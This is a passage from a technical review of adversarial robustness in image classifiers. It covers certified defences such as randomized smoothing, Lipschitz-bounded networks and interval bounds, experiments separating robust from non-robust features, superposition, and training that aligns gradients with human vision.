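Normally distributed noise is equally strong in every direction, and the perturbations it provably covers form exactly an L2 ball. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote probabilities would fail. An L-infinity guarantee therefore requires an L2 ball large enough to contain every allowed change. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, credit this conversion from L2 to L-infinity with the best certified L-infinity results from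 smoothing.

For a budget of 8/255, the required L2 radius grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, from 1.74 on CIFAR-10 to 12.2 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Proving the CIFAR-10 radius with σ = 0.5 would take 99.975% of the votes. With σ = 1.0, about 96% would be enough, but the classifiers recognise only about half of the denoised pictures at that noise level. For ImageNet, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value, even if all 100,000 copies received the same label.

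Cohen and colleagues argue that high resolution also helps, because a classifier can average over neighbouring pixels and so tolerate stronger noise. Doubling the width and height allows σ to double, which offsets the doubling of the required radius but doesn't strengthen the L-infinity guarantee.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant *L*, the program can compute the certified L2 radius for an image from a single pass through the network, without a vote. By the margin bound, this radius is the margin divided by √2·*L*. The √2 appears because *L* applies to the whole list of scores, whereas the margin is the difference between two of them.

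A good value for *L* is hard to get. Each layer can magnify what the previous one passes on, so the layers' constants multiply, as Luo and colleagues prove. The product is often much too high, because successive layers need not stretch the same direction most. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, yet together they leave every input unchanged. To lower the bound to 1, training would have to shrink the weights fourfold in total. The network would then pass on only a quarter of every difference, including differences between classes, and its margins and certified radii would shrink accordingly.

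Norm-preserving layers avoid this problem. If a weight matrix *W* is orthogonal (*W*ᵀ*W* is the identity), then ‖*W*(*x* − *y*)‖ = ‖*x* − *y*‖ for any two inputs *x* and *y*. Such a layer can rotate or reflect its input but not stretch or shrink it. A stack of these layers has a constant of exactly 1, however deep it is, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network.

Training also has to enlarge the margins. With *L* = 1, a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) requires a margin of 0.2. A suitable loss is √2·ε minus the margin when this is positive and zero otherwise, so an image stops contributing once its certified radius reaches the perturbation budget ε. Brau and colleagues warn that without such a loss, the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

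Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to be so slow that most certified networks stayed small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every update, which keeps it orthogonal except for small numerical errors that they correct after every epoch. They also prove that a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore replaces the usual filters across neighbouring pixels with shifts, which mix neighbouring positions by moving some channels one step left, right, up or down between orthogonal layers. These changes made networks with one to two billion parameters practical.

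The table compares their results with those from smoothing. All radii are in the L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Work | Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 43.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 91.2% | 79.3% |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
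| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues' figures are the highest in their comparison of Lipschitz-bounded networks at these radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, the best earlier network reached 14.2%, but it had 51 million parameters, while theirs had two billion. At 36/255, an earlier network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% using synthetic images, which Hu and colleagues did not use there. On CIFAR-10, synthetic images raised the certified accuracy of one of their networks from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255. Training data therefore matters for certified accuracy as well as for adversarial training.

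Denoised smoothing is still far ahead on ImageNet at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' classifier must certify at least 65.5% of images at 0.424, about ten points more than Hu and colleagues' network, because certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. At 0.141, it is unclear from the published figures which is better. The Lipschitz-bounded network's certificate holds with certainty and takes a single pass to compute, but the network cannot be a standard vision transformer. Attention layers multiply their input by weights that depend on the same input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

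*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher figures on CIFAR-10, from 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 to 76.1% at a radius of 3, but these are L1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Every perturbation with an L1 norm of 0.5 also has an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so an L1 certificate covers fewer perturbations than an L2 certificate of the same radius. The method also calculates the effect of noise on a locally linearised version of the network, so a proof for the actual network would need to bound the approximation error.

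### Prototypes and rejection

Some designs combine a Lipschitz bound with a decision that people can inspect. A prototype classifier stores typical examples of each class and assigns an image to the class of the nearest one. Its certified radius follows directly from the distances to the prototypes. For photographs, however, it has to measure these distances in the output of a neural network, which may magnify a tiny change in the image. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the prediction is stable within *r* of the network's output, and the network is *L*-Lipschitz around the image, then the prediction is stable within *r*/*L* of the image.

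The researchers train the network on noisy copies of images and penalise it whenever the output changes by more than *L* times the change in the input. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 0.20, while models without the constraint collapsed. The researchers acknowledge that this accuracy is not certified, because random copies can miss the direction in which the output changes fastest. They also cite a prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein with 80.3% clean and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified radius is in LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference between images, so the certified figure is not comparable with the L2 results.

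Zhang and colleagues use the margin to reject suspicious images. If a perturbation of length at most ε has changed the prediction, the perturbed image lies within ε of a class boundary, so its margin is at most √2·*L*·ε. Rejecting every image with a margin this small therefore catches every successful attack of length at most ε. With a true Lipschitz bound, this means rejecting any image whose certificate is too small.

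For an ordinary network, the usable bound on *L* is far too large, so Zhang and colleagues estimate *L* near each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the successful attacks they tested, and 62% to 82% of these attacks met the condition for a formal guarantee. But at a budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. With an adversarially trained network, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

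### Interval bound training

Interval bounds give certificates directly in the L-infinity norm. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 becomes the interval from 112 to 128. The program calculates the smallest and largest values that each unit of the first layer could take, then uses these intervals to do the same for the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the program certifies the prediction. During training, the program computes the loss from the lowest score for the correct class and the highest scores for the others.

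The intervals are too wide because the method treats units as independent. If two units both equal the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Interval training therefore minimises an overestimate of the worst-case loss, which penalises harmless variation as well as dangerous variation. Adversarial training minimises an underestimate, since an attack may miss the maximum.

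Training with such bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy. The leaderboard network whose certified accuracy of 32.24% almost equals its accuracy under AutoAttack was trained this way, and its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

The leaderboard's best network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 41 points more than the verified network's certified accuracy. Most of this gap comes from the accuracy lost in making the verified network provable, since it withstands attack on fewer than half as many images as the best network. The gap does not mean that undiscovered perturbations exist for 41% of the images, because the two figures come from different networks and nobody has a useful proof for the more accurate one.

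Smoothing allows a comparison of certified accuracy with accuracy under attack at smaller L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.435. At that budget, Carlini and colleagues' classifier certifies at least 65.5% of images, while Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network classified 83.2% correctly under attack. On ImageNet, a budget of 1/255 requires a radius of 1.52. Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracy of 38.1% at a radius of 1.5 and 29.5% at 2.0, so the figure at 1.52 lies between these. By comparison, the adversarially trained Swin Transformer reached 72.46% under AutoAttack.

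Part of the gap comes from converting between norms. An L2 radius of 1.52 includes changing two pixel values across their full range, which an attacker with a budget of 1/255 cannot do. The smoothed classifier may therefore be safe against every permitted attack on many images for which its L2 certificate is too small. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the required radius of 1.74 is larger than any that Carlini and colleagues report. Their best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is 36.4%, so smoothing must certify less than that at 1.74, and it offers no clear advantage over interval bounds at the usual budget.

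## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features in the data

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy measure how stable a network's predictions are, but not which patterns in the image produce them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses manipulated training images to test whether networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that genuinely predict the class but that a small change can reverse.

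### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object is. They describe the case of two classes, with a label *y* of +1 or −1, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) over all images is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

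min (over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) of *y*·*f*(*x* + δ)

is also positive, where the attacker chooses the worst δ separately for every image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is non-robust. The weak features in the model by Tsipras and colleagues are non-robust in this sense, while the reliable one is robustly useful.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the norm and the budget, not on whether people would notice it.

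Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features that are equally useful. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of normally distributed inputs, which have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated features, one with mean 1 and variance 1 and the other with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But their weights are 1 and 10, so a small change to the second feature moves the classifier's score ten times as far as the same change to the first.

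For small L2 budgets, and with a slightly relaxed attacker, they prove that robust training replaces Σ with

Σ/2 + *I*/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.73. The gradient also points more nearly from one class mean to the other: the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.20 to 0.82.

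### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. For CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, say a frog, they picked another training image at random, say a truck.
3. They adjusted the truck's pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, until the activations in the robust network's last hidden layer were close to those for the frog.
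4. They labelled the result "frog" and added it to a new training set.
5. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

Because the starting image is random, anything in it that the robust network does not use is useless for classification. For example, leftover patterns from trucks are as common under the label "frog" as under any other label. As a control, the researchers built a second set using an ordinary network as the filter.

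| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with robust network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training, without any attacks, on the images rebuilt with the robust network gave the new network some robustness. Rebuilding the images from random noise instead of another photograph gave slightly more, with 29.40% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.5. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps and a different loss lowered accuracy by at most two points. Results were similar when the new network's architecture differed from the robust network's, so the images are unlikely to simply encode the robust network's weights. Vulnerability therefore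 depends on the data as well as the training method.

The new network still loses much of its robustness on the original test images. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on the original test images. About half of this drop comes from testing on new images and half from switching from rebuilt images to real photographs.

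The loss is even larger under the usual L-infinity budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where their adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. To find out why, they rebuilt the images again using the new network as the filter. These images looked like their random starting points rather than the labelled class, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had reintroduced non-robust features. They cite evidence that robust features can themselves consist of many non-robust ones, in which case no selection of images would separate the two. A training set can favour stable patterns without making the network compute them in a stable way. Adversarial training acts on the computation,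 which may be why it gives so much more robustness.

### Images labelled with the attacker's class

If non-robust features predict the class, a network that learns only those features should be able to classify clean photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by perturbing every training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelling it with that class. For example, a picture of a frog with a faint perturbation towards "ship" went into the new training set as a ship. On CIFAR-10, they perturbed each image over 100 steps and kept the total change within an L2 norm of 0.5, so to a person the pictures looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

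They chose the wrong class in two ways. With random relabelling, every class was equally likely, so a frog's shape gave no information about its new label. With fixed relabelling, each class took the label of the next one on the list, so every frog became a "horse" and every horse a "ship". The shape then predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would misclassify a clean frog as a horse. To classify it correctly, the network had to learn the perturbations towards "frog", which had been added to pictures of dogs.

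| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "bird" and "insect". The researchers limited perturbations on this dataset to an L2 norm of 3. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 classes, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 experiment and reached 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling.

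Accuracy is lower with fixed relabelling because the network also learns some of the misleading shapes. On CIFAR-10, the network gave 16.2% of clean test images the label of the next class. When the researchers used a robust network to compute the perturbations, 65.5% of the images received the next class's label and only 5.8% received the correct one. Perturbations of this size evidently add little that predicts the target class unless the network used to compute them depends on non-robust features.

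With random relabelling, faint robust cues could account for some of the accuracy. A perturbation towards "ship" may make the picture very slightly more ship-like in ways that a robust network would detect, and even a faint cue could help because the original shapes are uncorrelated with the random labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such cues explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment. Random relabelling with the robust network's perturbations still gave 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that these cues help. With fixed relabelling, any faint robust cue for the new label is opposed by a strong one for the old class. The 43.7% accuracy from fixed relabelling is therefore better evidence that non-robust features are useful, although it is the lower figure.

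The result also shows that not all non-robust features are of a trivial kind that the definitions allow. Such a feature is the sum of a robust feature and a quantity that is easy to change but useless for predicting the label. The sum correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse the correlation. If all non-robust features were like this, the perturbations would alter only the useless quantity, and a network trained on the perturbed images could not classify clean ones.

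Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations made for one network often fool another. Useful non-robust features would also explain this, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-relabelling images they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on clean images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture.

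### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

These experiments do not show that every adversarial perturbation exploits a useful feature. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, August 2019) collected responses from other researchers. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that reflect only quirks of one classifier. His attack lowers the target class's loss on the attacked network while lowering the true class's loss on a group of other networks trained in the same way. The resulting image fools the attacked network but not the others. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such images, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 11.3% with random relabelling and 7.8% with fixed relabelling, about what guessing would give.

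Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist, but reply that their experiments show non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, not the only one. They argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that fooled only one network were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

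The dispute is then about how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this by attacking one network and checking the effect on four others with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. They compared the four networks' average class probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. They divided this distance by its average for clean images from the two classes concerned. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' output about as much as a real picture of the target class would. A score near 0 means it hardly affected them, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

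With a cut-off of 0.10, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Attacks on an ordinary network at the usual budget of 8/255 therefore seem to work almost entirely through features that other networks share. Bugs may still exist at larger budgets, because the attack is designed to raise the target class's probability as far as possible and so may move on to a shared feature even where a bug would have been enough.

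Two further findings support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues took images perturbed by up to 16/255 and applied the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of the images made by an ordinary attack kept the attacker's class, compared with only 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method, of which 85.7% returned to the true class. Images with low scores lay in sharp, narrow dips of the loss, while those with high scores lay in regions about as flat as those around clean photographs.

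If bugs come from sharp dips, smoothing should remove them. The researchers tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights shift slightly. At 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L2 change needed to manipulate the shared features was 0.38 with or without this method, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the smoothed network was as vulnerable as the ordinary one. This is some of the clearest evidence that smoothing can remove many of a network's sharp dips while leaving it reliant on the same fragile patterns.

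The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features from the data. Networks of one architecture could also share quirks unrelated to the data, and a high score would then overstate the role of features. Crawford and colleagues add that bugs and feature-based perturbations probably lie on a continuum, so the percentages depend on the cut-off.

### Superposition

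Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the main cause of adversarial examples is how networks store features. A layer with 500 units could represent several thousand features if each is a direction in the 500-dimensional space of activations. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature also slightly activates others. This scheme, called superposition, works well on ordinary images because few features are active at once and the network learns negative offsets that cancel small amounts of this interference.

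An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the target has an offset of −0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, which the offset cancels. Raising all 50 by the same amount adds 0.25, which is more than the offset can cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same linear argument about pixels. Here it applies to internal features, and the effect can repeat at every layer.

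Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often inputs were zero, since such networks store more features per hidden unit when inputs are usually zero. They trained 30 networks on data in which each input was active between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked them with L2 changes of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. The correlation was about 0.99 when attacks were designed for each output separately.

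They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training on the same data reduced the number of features per unit. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

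For real networks the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders for several layers of each network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. With the same number of active entries, the approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features at once, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

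Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing it makes such a network robust. They accept that there may be other causes and don't know how much superposition contributes. The autoencoder result also has another possible explanation. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the error would fall because there are fewer features to approximate.

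The two accounts are compatible, because a pattern can predict the class in the data and still affect the class score through interference. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment in roughly this way, as training on overlapping combinations of useful features. If they are right, a more robust network can store fewer features, because it has less superposition.

### Clean photographs on which non-robust features mislead

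Features that are useful on average can still point to the wrong class on individual images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unmodified photographs on which non-robust features do this. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained for an L2 budget of 1. Both networks correctly classified about 66.1% of the images. Only the ordinary network was correct on about 10.0%, and only the robust one on about 4.3%. The robust network's clean accuracy was therefore 5.7 points lower, but the networks differed in whether they were correct on about 14.3% of the images.

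The trade-off gets worse as the training budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, the ordinary network correctly classified 7.6% of images that the robust one got wrong, while the robust one correctly classified 4.6% that the ordinary one got wrong. At a budget of 3, these figures were 16.9% and 3.6%. Across 17 robust networks of several architectures, the share of images that only the robust network classified correctly stayed between 3.1% and 5.3%.

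To test whether fine patterns cause the ordinary network's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues removed the high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, from the images. The ordinary network then correctly classified 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had got right before. On images that both networks had got right, the same filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 85.1%. But fine detail alone was rarely enough to reproduce a mistake. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified image onto another photograph, the ordinary network made the original mistake in only 0.17% of cases.

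The set of images that only the robust network got right changes easily. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 others. The sets for networks of different architectures usually overlapped by less than 15%.

These findings are weaker evidence for misleading non-robust features than they may seem. Any two networks disagree on some images, and Zhang and colleagues give no figures for a pair of ordinary networks. The ordinary network also misclassifies all the selected images by definition, so changing them cannot lower its accuracy. Some of the recovery after filtering or cropping would probably occur with any set of borderline images. Whatever the explanation, adversarial training lost at least 1.6 correct answers on clean photographs for each one it gained.

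### Medical images and the cost of discarding non-robust features

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured how useful non-robust features are and how much accuracy networks lose by avoiding them. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, at 32 by 32 pixels. For each dataset, they trained one network on the original images, one on images with random relabelling at 4/255, and one with TRADES, also at 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

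The networks trained with random relabelling scored well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue images of PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Since the labels were random, some of this accuracy may come from the faint robust cues that Goh described.

| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | TRADES |
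|---|---:|---:|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The corrupted images are the same test images after changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. TRADES lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, but raised it on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the others kept almost none.

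Discarding non-robust features therefore lowers accuracy on new, untampered images from the same source as the training images. On ImageNet, this loss grew with the training budget. Discarding them raises overall accuracy when attacks or poor image quality disturb the fine patterns often enough. The figures in the table imply that the TRADES network has the higher overall accuracy if more than about 37% of PathMNIST images or about 24% of OctMNIST images are corrupted. Mouton and colleagues caution that they did not train any network on such corruptions, and that doing so could narrow the gap and raise both thresholds. They also tested only artificial corruptions, not images from other hospitals or scanners.

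## Training experiments that steer models towards human vision

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that people can make sense of an adversarially trained network's input gradients. If a program changes a picture of a dog step by step to raise such a network's score for "cat", the picture takes on recognisable cat features. With an ordinary network, it mostly becomes grainy. Gradients that people can make sense of are called perceptually aligned. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also reports them under randomized smoothing, so they do not depend on training with adversarial images. Other researchers have tested the reverse, whether a network becomes robust when they steer it towards human vision through its gradients, its use of shape or its resemblance to the brain.

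### Aligned gradients as a training target

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks for aligned gradients using only unmodified images. For each training image *x*, they minimised

ℓ(*x*) + λ · Σₖ (1 − cos(∇*zₖ*(*x*), *gₖ*(*x*))),

where *zₖ* is the score of class *k*, *gₖ*(*x*) is a target direction for that score's gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The added term is zero when every gradient points exactly along its target. Because the cosine ignores length, the term does not directly reward small gradients, unlike the sensitivity penalties.

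Nobody knows the correct gradient for a photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image towards a representative of class *k*: an arbitrary training image, the average of all the training images in the class, or the nearest image in a small sample. The fourth uses a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log *p*(*k* | *x*) = ∇ log *p*(*x* | *k*) − ∇ log *p*(*x*).

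A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right for a noisy version of the image. The first is the direction that makes the image a more plausible member of class *k*, and the second is the direction that makes it a more plausible image of any kind. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction that makes it look more like class *k* in particular.

AutoAttack gave the following accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not design an adaptive attack for their method.

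| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbours | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
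| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Alignment clearly produces robustness. Even a crude target, the class average, raised accuracy under L2 attacks from zero to 47%. With the diffusion model's gradients as the target, the network trailed adversarial training by 5.4 points at the L2 budget and by 13.6 points at the L∞ budget of 8/255. Ganz and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity, a Euclidean measure, favours the L2 norm.

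The method did better than adversarial training when data was scarce. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target gave 43.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 reached 61.02% at the L2 budget, 18 points more than with adversarial training, but was slightly behind at 8/255. However, these baselines are weak. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained transformers to more than 70% at 8/255 by adding synthetic images. Ganz and colleagues also added their term to TRADES and raised robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%, but other groups get about 53% with TRADES alone on that architecture.

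It is harder to tell whether the robustness comes from the gradients' resemblance to objects. A larger λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the network more robust, but the targets may also encourage smoothness. If the target is the class average *r*, the gradient should point along *r* − *x*, which is the gradient of −½‖*x* − *r*‖². The difference between two such class scores is linear in *x*, so it has no curvature, and its weights are the difference between two blurry class averages. A network that came close to this target would therefore be both aligned and smooth.

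### Separating the gradient's direction from its size

In *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues used controls that address part of this problem. Their loss favours a gradient of the correct class's score that is small and points along a target. To make each target, they averaged an adversarially trained network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad, and set values close to the mean to zero. As controls, they shuffled the pixels of each target or took the targets from an ordinary network.

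The table shows results for their WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under 40-step projected gradient descent. The adversarially trained network was trained on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 80/255, or about 0.31.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled targets | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
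| Targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

The gradient's direction matters as well as its length. With shuffled targets, the network still learned to have small gradients, and this alone gave it some protection against perturbations of 4/255. Unshuffled targets added another 17 points. On MNIST, robustness fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of each target's pixels, even though the gradients got shorter.

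Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness. But their best targets come from a network that is already robust, so the new network may be copying some of that network's behaviour. They reply that SmoothGrad targets worked better than the robust network's plain gradients, which reached only 8.2% at 8/255. But SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a neighbourhood, so its targets are smoother as well as easier to read. The attack they used was also not adaptive and was weaker than AutoAttack, which defeated the separate defence that trained for image-like Jacobians.

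### Shape instead of texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while ordinary networks rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure the difference with cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, counting only those that match either the shape's class or the texture's class. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), people score 0.96 out of 1. A network can score highly if it follows the shape on a few images and gives nonsensical answers on the rest, because the measure leaves those out.

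In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tried to make networks rely more on shape. They used style transfer to repaint the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which mostly preserved the outlines but stopped the textures from predicting the class. They reported that networks trained on these images coped better with noise and other image distortions, though this is a different test from coping with an attack.

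In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared how robust four ResNet-50s were to attacks and corruptions of ImageNet images. One had been trained on stylised images and on images with noise chosen to mislead it. The attack column gives average accuracy under projected gradient descent in three norms, with L-infinity budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255. The corruption column covers 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion.

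| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Stylised images and noise | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Visual-cortex front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

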